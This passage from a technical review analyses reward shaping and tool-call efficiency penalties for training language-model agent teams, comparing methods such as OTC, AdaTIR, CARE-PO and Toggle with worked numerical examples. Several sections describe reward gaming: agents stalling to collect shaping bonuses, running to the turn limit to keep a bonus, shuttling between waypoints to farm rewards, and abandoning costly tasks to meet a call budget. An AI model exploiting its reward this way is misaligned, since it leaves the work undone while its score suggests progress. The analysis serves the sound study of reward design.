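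Shaping can still change which equilibrium a team reaches. Suppose two sub-agents each choose a file format for their results. The team earns 1 if both choose JSON, 0.6 if both choose plain text, and nothing if they differ. Both agreements are equilibria. An agent does better with JSON only if its partner chooses JSON more than 37.5% of the time, so the agents' early choices can determine which equilibrium they reach. A potential that favours drafts in JSON may lead both agents to choose JSON more often than that, while one that favours plain text may leave them at the equilibrium that earns only 0.6.

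A shaping potential can change how agents explore. Under standard conditions, an agent that learns alone still reaches an optimal policy, but in a team the change in exploration can change the agents' final policies. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress this difference in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* and cite earlier experiments in which shaping made teams more likely to reach an equilibrium with a higher return.

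Xiao and colleagues used a potential to divide work among agents. In one simulation, several agents had to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Any assignment of agents to landmarks would do, but agents that kept changing their targets got in each other's way. Xiao and colleagues therefore based the potential on each agent's distance to a landmark of its own. The agents learned to cover all the landmarks with this shaping, but failed to cover even some of them with the sparse reward alone.

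### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by updating the model that estimates the chance of success. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantees still hold if the reward uses the potential of each state at the time the agent arrived there:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the arrival times. The sum telescopes as before because the same number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated the result with random potentials that never converged.

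The training software has to store each state's potential rather than compute it twice. Suppose a language-model judge assigns a state a potential of 0.4 when the team arrives and 0.6 when the team leaves. If the software subtracts the second number, the team loses 0.2 for reasons unrelated to its actions. This can happen even if nobody has updated the judge, because a judge's outputs often vary for the same input.

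### A penalty that comes back at the end

Potential-based shaping can't make a team use fewer calls than the task reward already favours. For example, the most natural potential for saving calls is −λ times the number of calls so far. With γ = 1, each call lowers this potential by λ, so the team immediately receives a penalty of λ. When the task ends, the potential returns to zero, which gives the team a reward that cancels all the penalties.

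The table applies this potential to the four rollouts from the first section with λ = 0.02 and compares it with an ordinary penalty of 0.02 per call.

| Rollout | Outcome | Calls | Charges | Refund | Total with refund | Total with lasting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 12 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
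| D | 0 | 15 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

With the refund, A and B are equally good, although B used twice as many calls. The lasting penalty changes the goal so that A ranks above B, which is what a designer who pays for the calls wants. If one more search raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it is worthwhile with the refund but not with the lasting penalty, because it adds 0.01 to the expected outcome and incurs a penalty of 0.02.

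A designer who wants to reduce the cost of calls therefore needs a lasting penalty and has to decide how much success to give up for each call saved, which the theorem does not determine.

### Why whole-rollout comparisons cancel the shaping

The refunded totals in the table equal the outcome rewards, so they give the same group-relative advantages, +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Shaping with any potential leaves the advantages unchanged if γ = 1 and the final potential is zero. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation.

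Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so potential-based shaping has no effect. Agent Lightning's original algorithm, which adds up a rollout's step rewards before training, would cancel the shaping too. If an extra reward changes the advantages in such a system, it does not meet the conditions for potential-based shaping and may be changing the goal.

Shaping can only help an algorithm that gives different credit to different steps. Such an algorithm can score each action by the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from step t to the end add up to −Φ(sₜ), which depends on the state but not on the action taken there. This sum therefore acts as a baseline and can at most make the estimates less noisy.

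Xiao and colleagues instead use a critic, a network V that estimates the return from each state. They score an action by

δ = r + F + γV(s′) − V(s)

so a good action can earn credit before the outcome arrives. The benefit is largest early in training. Once the critic has learned the shaped returns, its estimates are lower by Φ(s) and Φ(s′), and the potentials cancel out of the formula.

If the potential also depends on the action, it shifts Q by different amounts for different actions, and without a correction the policy update would favour the wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore add the potential back when they update the policy. Their convergence proof assumes a linear critic, so it does not directly cover neural network critics.

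The gain in learning speed varies between tasks. Xiao and colleagues found large improvements in three simulations where agents move in two dimensions. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain over ordinary shaping terms, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. Neither result shows how much faster a team of language models would learn.

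### Conditions that are easy to break

The shaping term and the learning algorithm must use the same discount factor. Ritz and colleagues used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments. With this mismatch, the potentials don't fully cancel, and every step after the first adds about 5% of the potential of the state it starts in. Waiting for ten steps in a state with potential 0.4 therefore adds about 0.16 to the discounted return. A team whose attempt is failing would gain by stalling, although a team on its way to success would lose more than this by delaying the outcome reward.

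The final potential must be zero however the rollout ends, including when it hits a limit on turns or context length. If the software sets the potential to zero only when the team submits an answer, a team can keep its accumulated bonus by running until it hits the limit. In one experiment, Ritz and colleagues avoided this by moving all agents to an extra state with zero potential at the end of each rollout.

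In that experiment, Ritz and colleagues left out the separate task reward and put everything, including completed tasks, into the potential. They also set both discount factors to 1. Taken literally, this gives every rollout from the same start the same total reward, so no policy is better than any other. The agents still learned to finish their tasks, perhaps because their value estimates did not fully reflect the final deduction. The other experiments had no such deduction, so changes in potential acted as ordinary, lasting rewards, such as 1 for a finished task and −0.1 for a step.

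Common training techniques can also affect whether the guarantees hold. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers (stores of old experience that the algorithm reuses), learned critics and reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that have this effect. Clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range, is a simple example. Suppose a team gains six bonuses of 0.5 and should lose 3 at the end. If the software clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the team loses only 1 and keeps 2.

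### Learning the extra reward automatically

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead replaces the sparse reward with a learned one, which a network produces at every step. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train on the current learned reward while the software stores short segments of their behaviour. In the second, the software compares pairs of segments by the original reward and adjusts the network so that the better segment of each pair receives the higher total learned reward.

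Abboud and Gal prove that replacing the reward preserves the Nash equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the new reward ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the original. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a rollout. The proof also assumes that the same actions always lead to the same result.

This assumption matters because preserving the order of results does not preserve the size of the differences between them. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better on average, at 0.6. A learned reward that turns 0.5 into 0.9 keeps all three results in the same order but makes the safe action better. Language models sample their responses at random and their tools sometimes fail, so the theorem does not cover most of the teams discussed so far. Even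 in a predictable environment, a trained network matches the original order only approximately.

The experiments used 8, 16 or 32 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a grid with obstacles. Agents originally earned a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint on the path to a goal, but Abboud and Gal gave it to them only every 20 steps to make it sparse. With 16 agents learning independently, the cumulative original reward at the end of training was about 2,156 with ARMS, 1,307 with a distance-based potential, and 1,213 without shaping. ARMS had no advantage when agents received the reward at every step.

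The agents trained in these runs reached almost no goals. With 16 agents, throughput (goals reached by all agents divided by the number of steps) was 0.002, or about half a goal for the whole team per 256-step episode. Abboud and Gal explain that agents can collect waypoint rewards by moving back and forth. A replacement that copies the order of the original reward also has this flaw.

Training with much more exploration raised throughput to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode. On 50 new maps, agents trained this way with ARMS also collided less often than those trained with the other two methods. With 32 agents, they had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance-based potential and 7.8 without shaping. The published throughput table covers only ARMS, so it does not show whether the other methods reached more or fewer goals.

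### Annealing

Many designers use an ordinary bonus and anneal it, which means reducing its weight to zero during training. Kimi K2.5, covered in a later section, does this for some of its rewards. By the end, the reward depends only on the goal, so the final objective is correct. But the agents are not guaranteed to reach a good policy for that objective, because they start the last phase with habits learned from the bonus.

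Suppose a bonus for tool calls has reduced the probability of answering without a tool to 0.1%. Even if answering directly is better once the bonus is removed, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight rollouts will contain a direct answer. In the other groups, the algorithm can't compare direct answers with tool use. In a team, the agents may also have settled into an equilibrium that none of them can improve on alone. Annealing a potential-based term avoids changing the goal during training, provided the software stores each state's potential when the agent reaches that state, but the team can still reach a poor equilibrium.

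Ritz and colleagues tried the opposite schedule, training eight agents on the basic task and adding most of the penalties later. When each agent learned independently, violations fell nearly to the level reached with all the penalties from the start, and the agents finished sooner. With VDN, an algorithm that trains the agents on a shared reward, the same schedule disrupted learning, and the agents finished only slightly sooner than with all the penalties from the start. Each change of reward also came with a reset that made the agents explore more, which may explain some of the improvement.

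## Combining task success with efficiency in one formula

A designer who wants a lasting penalty for tool calls still has to decide how to combine it with task success. The designer can subtract a penalty for each call, count efficiency only when the answer is correct, multiply success by an efficiency score, or limit the number of calls. The same rollouts can rank quite differently under these options.

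### A price for every call

The additive form is the simplest:

reward = outcome − price × number of calls

The table applies it at three prices to the four rollouts from the first section.

| Price per call | A: correct, 6 calls | B: correct, 12 calls | C: wrong, 2 calls | D: wrong, 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −1.80 |

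With a penalty of 0.05 per call, both correct rollouts score higher than both wrong ones. At 0.10, B, which solves the task in twelve calls, ties with C, which gives up after two. At 0.12, C scores higher than B. In general, a correct rollout with n calls beats a wrong one with m calls only if the penalty per call is below 1/(n − m), which is 1/10 for B and C. If the software stops every rollout at 20 calls, any penalty below 1/20 keeps all correct rollouts ahead of all wrong ones.

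Group-relative training can start to reward giving up before the ranking changes, because D's large penalty lowers the group's mean reward. With a penalty weight of 0.08, C's reward is −0.16 and the mean is −0.20, so C becomes more likely even though it still ranks below B.

The additive form has the advantage that its penalty per call is easy to interpret. At 0.05, a call is worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. If a penalty of 0.12 reflects the designer's true preference, ranking C above B is correct, because B's twelve calls incur a total penalty of 1.44 and its answer earns only 1. The additive form also gives C and D different rewards, so a team learns to make fewer calls on tasks it can't solve. It causes problems when the designer has chosen the penalty by trial and error and would actually accept twelve calls to get a right answer.

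### Counting efficiency only for correct answers

A gate applies the efficiency term only when the answer is correct and gives every wrong answer zero, so rollout C gains nothing by stopping early. The total penalty must also stay below the value of a correct answer. At 0.10 per call, B would earn −0.20, which is less than C's zero, even though B is correct. A suitable reward for a correct rollout would be 1 − 0.5 × calls/20, with a cap of 20 calls. A would then earn 0.85, B 0.70, and C and D zero.

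*R²* (2026), on models that inspect images with tools, uses a gate in the advantage instead of the reward. It compares resource use only among the correct rollouts in a group. Those that use less than average get a positive efficiency advantage, and those that use more get a negative one. If no rollout is correct, or all the correct ones use the same amount, the efficiency advantage is zero. This training reduced the average number of calls by 12.4% compared with ordinary GRPO, at similar accuracy.

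A product formula multiplies the task outcome by an efficiency factor. When the outcome is either 0 or 1, the product acts as a gate, since a failed task earns zero however efficient it was. A product differs from a gate when answers can earn partial credit. Raising the efficiency factor from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.2 to the reward for a perfect answer but only 0.02 for an answer worth 0.1, so efficiency matters more for better answers. One drawback is that multiplying by several factors can shrink the reward quickly. Three factors of 0.6 reduce the reward for a correct answer from 1 to about 0.22.

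Both forms give C and D the same score, and a group in which every rollout fails provides no signal. Giving failures some credit for progress fixes this, but can again score failures above successes. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, rewards a completed task with the product of a length factor and a repetition factor. A failed task earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variation in reward. However, a completed task earns only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if it takes 47 or more steps with some repetition, and nothing if it has four identical calls, while a failed task with nine of the ten required actions and no repetition earns 0.27.

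### A limit with a learned price

Designers often know how much they can spend but not how much success one call is worth. They can then ask for the highest success rate at which the average number of calls stays within a budget. The usual method keeps the additive reward and adjusts its price after every round of training:

new price = old price + step size × (average calls − budget)

The four rollouts average 8.75 calls, so with a budget of 8 and a step size of 0.01, the penalty per call rises by 0.0075. It keeps rising until the average comes down to 8, and falls when the average drops below 8, though never below zero. Because the limit applies to the average, the team can still make fifteen calls on one task if it makes fewer on others.

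A learned penalty per call has the same weakness as a fixed one. If the team cannot do its work in eight calls, the penalty keeps rising, and once it passes 0.10, C scores higher than B. The team can then meet the budget by abandoning the tasks that need the most calls. Capping the penalty at 1/20 prevents this when rollouts have at most 20 calls, but the team may then exceed the budget.

A stricter version sets a limit for each rollout and gives zero reward to any rollout that exceeds it. With a limit of eight calls, A earns 1 and the other three earn 0, so B's correct answer earns the same reward as a wrong one. The methods in the rest of this section set their penalties or limits by rule rather than learning them from a budget.

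### Comparing with the shortest correct rollout

A fixed penalty per call reduces the reward most on tasks that need many calls. At 0.05 per call, a three-call lookup loses 0.15 and a fifteen-call investigation loses 0.75, even if neither makes an unnecessary call. Many methods therefore compare the number of calls made with the number the task seems to need.

The standard for efficiency can come from the group of rollouts. Hongru Wang and colleagues introduced a method called OTC in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (2025). Its standard is the smallest number of tool calls in any correct rollout of the same task. They reported up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), R1-Searcher++ similarly rewards the correct answer that needed the fewest retrievals.

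Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, use this standard to train web research agents. If a correct rollout makes n calls and the cheapest correct rollout on the same question makes m, its tool factor is

2e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (n − m)/m

In the example, m is 6. A has a factor of 1, and B, with twice as many calls, has a factor of 0.54. A second factor is calculated the same way from the number of generated tokens, because an agent might otherwise replace searches with long reasoning. The reward is correctness multiplied by both factors.

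This standard needs no labels, and the agent has already achieved it. But it changes during training. Once the agent finds a four-call solution, A's six calls earn a factor of only 0.76. The reward therefore keeps favoring fewer calls, however short the rollouts become.

A lucky guess can also set the standard, because m is zero if one rollout answers correctly without calling a tool. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so x is about 100 million for a correct rollout with one search, and the factor is practically zero. Suppose a group of eight has one lucky guess, three correct answers that took searches and four wrong answers. The guess has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven all have −0.38, whether right or wrong. Such guesses may be rare on the difficult research questions in this study, but many agents also handle questions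 they can sometimes answer from memory.

Xie and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate short, correct rollouts and then applied the reward. When they started from Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing research agent, the reinforcement learning stage cut tool-call rounds by 22% to 51% on four benchmarks and raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. The main comparison has no run trained on correctness alone, so it does not show how much of the accuracy gain came from the efficiency factors. They also started from a weaker general model that had been making too few tool calls. The two stages together increased its rounds on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, from 25.8 to 47.2, while accuracy rose from 2.9% to 32.8%.

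### Making allowance for difficult tasks

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalises tool calls only in correct rollouts, and only on tasks that are easy for the current model. A task counts as easy if fewer than 80% of its rollouts fail, so in the paper's groups of 16, four correct rollouts are enough.

The penalty follows a sine curve up to the limit on tool calls. With a limit of four, the first call adds 38% of the maximum penalty and the fourth adds 8%. The penalty therefore discourages the first call more than any later one.

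Adding the penalty directly to the reward causes a problem in groups where every answer is correct, because the advantages then depend only on the number of calls. If seven rollouts make one call and the eighth makes two, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65 however small the penalty is. Training can't favor fewer calls unless some correct rollouts get lower advantages than others, but −2.65 is a very strong push against one extra call.

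Fang and Sun therefore calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency and keep the efficiency part slightly smaller than the correctness part. When half the group is correct, each correct rollout starts at +1, and inefficiency can lower it only to about +0.11. When all are correct, only a small constant remains. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training without this limit became unstable after about 1,100 steps. The difference in accuracy was less clear, as the model solved 15 of 60 competition problems without the limit, 18 with it, and 16 with no efficiency penalty at all.

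How much the method reduces tool calls depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model made 0.02 calls per problem, compared with 0.83 under ordinary GRPO, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On a third set, AMC23, accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions with a search engine, calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. A model can learn to do arithmetic without a tool more easily than it can learn facts it has never seen.

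Fang and Sun also claim a decisive advantage over OTC. On AIME 2024, AdaTIR's tool productivity (accuracy divided by the average number of calls) is 66.6, against 18.2 for OTC. But OTC was allowed three calls per problem and AdaTIR only one, although the paper's text describes a limit of one for both. The limit alone makes a large difference. ToRL, a baseline with no efficiency reward, scores 10.6 with three calls allowed and 29.7 with one.

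Compared with ToRL under the same limit, AdaTIR raised productivity by 124% on AIME 2024, while OTC raised it by 72%. On AIME 2025, OTC had the larger gain, at 80% compared with 43% for AdaTIR. AdaTIR preserved accuracy better on AIME 2025, but OTC's loss of 3.3 points there is one problem out of 30. These results do not establish which method is better.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the penalty weaker as difficulty increases. If d is the share of rollouts that fail, a correct answer earns

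d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

Extra calls are those beyond the number made in the shortest correct rollout. In the four-rollout example, d is 0.5, so A earns 1.00 and B earns 0.50. A correct rollout never earns less than d, and d is above zero in any group that contains a wrong answer, so correct rollouts always earn more than wrong ones. If only one rollout in ten succeeds, it earns at least 0.9 however many calls it makes.

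To find out which tasks need tools, Chen and colleagues disable the tools in at least 2 of every 16 rollouts. Otherwise, a model that always searches would produce no evidence that it could have answered directly. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls on nine benchmarks and improved average performance by a relative 7% to 10%. The method also gives extra weight to high-uncertainty tokens, so the reward is not the only possible cause of these improvements. Removing the efficiency part of the reward raised the number of calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2. On mathematics problems, the number of calls barely changed.

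### Fixing the budget before training

Success rates measure how hard a task is for the current model, so they change as it learns. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates before training starts how many calls each task needs.

They began by studying waste in 221 rollouts on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. The rollouts came from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Another language model judged whether each call could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence. It found at least one removable call in 183 rollouts (82.8%) and classed 68.0% of all calls as removable. The proportion of rollouts with waste was similar for both models. Because the calls were judged in hindsight, those classed as removable probably include searches that were reasonable to try but found nothing.

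Wrong answers were much more common with some kinds of waste than with others. Of the 183 rollouts, 91% included calls that returned nothing new, and 42% of those rollouts ended in a wrong answer. Repeated calls appeared in 63% of rollouts, of which 68% ended in a wrong answer. In 41.5% of rollouts, the agent saw a clue but didn't follow it up, and 74% of those ended in a wrong answer. Difficult questions may cause both the waste and the errors. Still, a penalty based only on the number of calls penalizes repeated and useful searches equally and does not account for ignored clues.

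To set a task's reference budget, a judge model reduces an existing successful rollout to its essential steps and lists the evidence those steps must find. A second prompt checks that the shortened solution is coherent and achievable. The 300 training tasks had budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while their original solutions used 7 to 12. The budget in *Synthesize and Reward* also comes from a reference solution, but it leaves room for extra calls.

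The reward is a product:

R = V × [1 + λ tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is the value of the result. It is 1 for a correct answer and b × coverage for a wrong one, where coverage is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the efficiency factor in the square brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The cost u is

u = charged calls / reference budget + (1 − coverage)

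An exact repeat counts as two calls, and missing half the evidence counts as much as using half the budget. The efficiency factor is 1 at u = 1, and the constant γ determines how steeply it falls as calls increase.

Suppose the example task has a budget of 4, A and B found all the evidence, and C and D found half. Suppose also that no call is an exact repeat, γ is 1, and b is 0.2.

| Rollout | Cost u | Value V | Efficiency factor | Reward |
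|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| D | 4.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

All four are in the order that most designers would want, and C and D have different scores. A correct answer always earns at least 1 − λ, and a wrong one at most b(1 + λ), so successes stay ahead of failures if

b < (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, b must be below 1/3. Ye and colleagues use at most 0.30, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.5. *Bench2Robust* has no such margin. The bound on b applies only to rewards, so a correct rollout can still have a negative advantage if the others in its group were correct with fewer calls.

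An incorrect budget changes how strongly the reward favours fewer calls, but using fewer calls still earns a higher reward when outcome and coverage are the same. The method needs a successful solution and an automatically checkable answer for every training task, which many real tasks lack.

Ye and colleagues also let users choose how much effort the agent should make. During training, some prompts carry a low-effort tag and others a high-effort tag. Low effort uses a larger γ, so a call near the reference budget lowers the reward 2.25 times as much as it does under high effort. A later section covers ToolOrchestra, an orchestrator whose reward is weighted by the user's preferences.

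### Results by model size

The table gives results on 165 GAIA questions. Success rates are percentages, and OTC is Ye and colleagues' own version of the method.

| Model | Before training: success / calls | OTC: success / calls | CARE-PO low: success / calls | CARE-PO high: success / calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5 / 8.27 | 28.1 / 4.14 | 31.9 / 5.01 | 31.9 / 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2 / 8.26 | 40.6 / 5.01 | 39.8 / 3.42 | 43.8 / 4.44 |
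| 27B | 51.3 / 10.66 | 52.1 / 5.57 | 57.4 / 5.20 | 54.7 / 6.12 |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the trained model had a higher success rate and made fewer calls than the untrained model. The exception is the 9B model at low effort, which made 59% fewer calls with about the same success rate. High effort gave a better success rate than low effort only at 9B. At 4B, high effort led to more calls without solving more questions, and at 27B, low effort did better.

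Much of the reduction in calls came from ending searches that were unlikely to succeed. The untrained 9B model reached the 20-call limit on 15.6% of questions and almost always answered those wrongly. At low effort this share fell to 1.4%, which accounts for 58.5% of the reduction. The judge model classed about a fifth of the removed calls as necessary. Because an agent processes earlier tool results again at every turn, making fewer calls also reduced the total context processed, by 67%.

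The losses appear on four sets of questions that usually need only two facts, where the 9B model did worse than before training at both effort levels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the four, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. OTC scored 70.6% there, and at 9B it had the best combined score for success and calls on all four sets. The 27B model's success did not change significantly, and the 4B model improved significantly on three sets at high effort. Ye and colleagues note that the 9B model cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at low effort, on questions where few calls were unnecessary.

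### Training that eliminates tool calls

During longer training, the 27B model with OTC stopped using tools almost entirely, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300. Ye and colleagues refer to this as call-count collapse. It happened again in a 1,000-step run, in which the success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse. The 27B results for OTC in the table come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

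A penalty on calls can make tool use collapse even when tools are useful. Suppose an agent answers correctly 60% of the time from memory and 75% of the time with four searches. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the average reward for searching is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, less than the 0.60 for answering directly. A gate doesn't prevent this. If it reduces the reward for a correct answer with four searches to 0.75, the average reward for searching is still only 0.56.

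Once calls become rare, the agent has little chance to relearn them. At an average of 0.01 calls per rollout, at least 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no calls. Habits learned from a bonus can likewise persist after the bonus is annealed.

CARE-PO counters both parts of this process. An agent that answers correctly without making any calls finds no evidence, so it is counted as using one full reference budget and earns 1.00. An agent that finds all the evidence in fewer calls than the budget earns more. But an agent that goes over budget still earns less than one that guesses correctly, as A does in the example with 0.77. Ye and colleagues also add the original successful rollout to each group during training. If most of the agent's own attempts fail, this rollout has a positive advantage, and training makes its sequence of calls more likely. When the rollout scores below average,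 they set its advantage to zero so that training doesn't make that sequence less likely.

With these measures, the 27B model settled at about three calls per rollout in the 1,000-step run, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made no call. The comparison with OTC changes the budget, the penalty for missing evidence and the added rollout all at once, so it does not show which of them prevented the collapse. Removing only the penalty for missing evidence raised the 9B model's calls from 3.42 to 4.00 and barely changed its success rate. Ye and colleagues did not report separate tests of the fixed budget or the added rollout.

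### When to start charging for calls

Early in training, an agent often writes bad queries or misreads the results, so its tool calls contribute little. A strong penalty on those calls may then teach it to avoid tools before it has learned to use them. Chen and colleagues make this argument against OTC, but they do not compare early penalties with late ones. Their difficulty weighting delays the penalty automatically because most rollouts fail at first. In their tests, different penalty strengths gave similar performance for about the first 25 steps. Later, a moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very large one reduced it.

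*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from agents that can zoom in on parts of an image. One agent used its zoom tool in about 20% of early rollouts and later abandoned it. Another never had access to the tool and finished with 58.1% accuracy, 1.1% below the first. Early practice with the tool may have helped the first agent even after it stopped using it. However, the difference is small, and the second agent was denied the tool rather than penalized for using it.

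*Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) optimises accuracy and efficiency separately, so that an agent learns to solve a task before it learns to use fewer tools. Yan et al. report far fewer tool calls and higher accuracy.

Switching the limit on and off is another possibility. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the model, describes a method called Toggle that limits the number of tokens in an answer. Moonshot had found that models trained under a strict budget could not make good use of extra tokens when they were available later. Toggle therefore alternates between two phases, each lasting a fixed number of training iterations:

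- In the limited phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within the budget. The limit applies only to problems on which the model's average accuracy has reached a chosen threshold.
- In the unlimited phase, the reward ignores the budget, and answers can run to the normal maximum length.

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct answers. Moonshot calculates it once at the start of training, so it does not shrink as the answers get shorter.

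If Toggle limited calls instead of tokens and the example task had a budget of eight calls, B would earn 0 in the limited phase and 1 in the unlimited phase, while A would earn 1 in both. With an accuracy threshold of 60%, the limit would not apply yet because only half of the four rollouts are correct.

Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reports 25% to 30% fewer output tokens on average with a negligible effect on performance. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote shorter answers on general knowledge and science benchmarks. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained with a constant budget, so it doesn't show how much the alternation contributed. It also doesn't show how Toggle would affect tool calls, which matters because an agent that skips a search has to do without the result, while a shorter explanation may contain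 the same information.

### From single agents to teams

The results for OTC, SlimSearcher, AdaTIR, *Learning When Not to Act*, CARE-PO and Toggle come from training single agents. The arithmetic that gives successes a higher reward than failures also applies to a team's total reward, but the measured savings may not hold for teams, because a team has other ways to reduce the penalized quantity.

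The count has to include every agent's tool calls. Suppose an orchestrator makes two calls and creates three sub-agents that make five each. The team has made 17 calls, but a counter on the orchestrator's own tools shows two. An orchestrator trained on that counter would get a higher reward by delegating everything, however many calls the team made in total.

The standard for efficiency also has to suit a team. A reference budget based on one agent's solution may be too small if two sub-agents both need to read the same page. The orchestrator often worked alone in the shortest correct rollout, so comparing other rollouts with it would discourage delegation even when sub-agents finish the task much sooner. If time matters, the designer has to penalize elapsed time separately.

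CARE-PO's evidence check would also need to change for teams. It looks for each required fact in the tool results, but a sub-agent may find a fact and leave it out of its report, so the orchestrator answers without it. Coverage should count only the evidence that reaches the agent writing the answer.

These formulas transfer most directly when only the orchestrator learns and the sub-agents stay fixed, as in E³-Orch and Kimi K2.5. If several agents learn at once, a task's success rate can change because a teammate improved. That also changes the difficulty AdaTIR uses to decide whether to penalize calls. The agents also need a way to tell whose calls were wasteful, which the next section covers.

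*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* varied a threshold on tool costs when training its orchestrator. On mathematics tasks, a threshold of 4 reduced resource use by about 14% but also lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

*Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) trains a model to choose a team for each query, including the agents' roles, tools and connections. Its reward combines task success with penalties for tokens, latency, tool calls and the number of agents. The tool penalty is the number of calls divided by 6, up to a maximum of 1, and the agent penalty reaches its maximum at eight agents. These caps stop the penalties from growing without limit, but they also mean that rollouts A, B and D, with 6, 12 and 15 calls, would all receive the same tool penalty. Only the token and latency penalties could still favour A over B.

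## Turning the team's reward into a learning signal for each agent

A reward formula ranks a team's rollouts. The training algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, and this conversion can change how much each part of the reward counts. The designer also has to decide which agents to credit for a success and which to penalize for the calls.

### How a tiny penalty can drive the whole update

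Suppose four rollouts of a task all reach the correct answer, with 6, 8, 10 and 12 tool calls, and the reward is 1 − λ × calls. The average is 9 calls, so the rewards differ from their mean by 3λ, λ, −λ and −3λ, and their standard deviation is about 2.24λ. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation cancels λ and gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for every positive λ. A penalty of 0.0001 per call therefore changes the policy as much as a penalty of 0.1.

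The same penalty has little effect when some answers are wrong. In the four-rollout example from the first section, with a penalty of 0.02 per call, rollout A (correct, 6 calls) has an advantage only 0.24 higher than rollout B (correct, 12 calls). In the all-correct group, the difference in advantage between 6 and 12 calls is 2.68, about eleven times as large.

All-correct groups become more common as a team improves. All eight rollouts succeed in 0.4% of groups if the team solves a task half the time, and in 43% of groups if it solves the task 90% of the time. The penalty therefore accounts for a growing share of the training, even though λ stays the same.

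Dividing by the standard deviation does much less harm when rewards are only 0 or 1. In a group of eight that contains both, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on models that recommend items to users, calculates that the scaling then varies by a factor of at most 1.51. The scaling has no such bound when rewards can lie close together. When the reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item, a single person's vote could produce the same advantage as a unanimous vote. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but a different model trained normally with an added control on output length, so the paper treats the calculation as a worst case.

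*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts per group, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The division can also change the final policy. In the paper's analysis of a bonus for diverse answers, it shifts the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

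A penalty can also make correct rollouts less likely. For the reward above, a correct rollout has a negative advantage if

λ × (its calls − the group's average calls) > share of the group that failed

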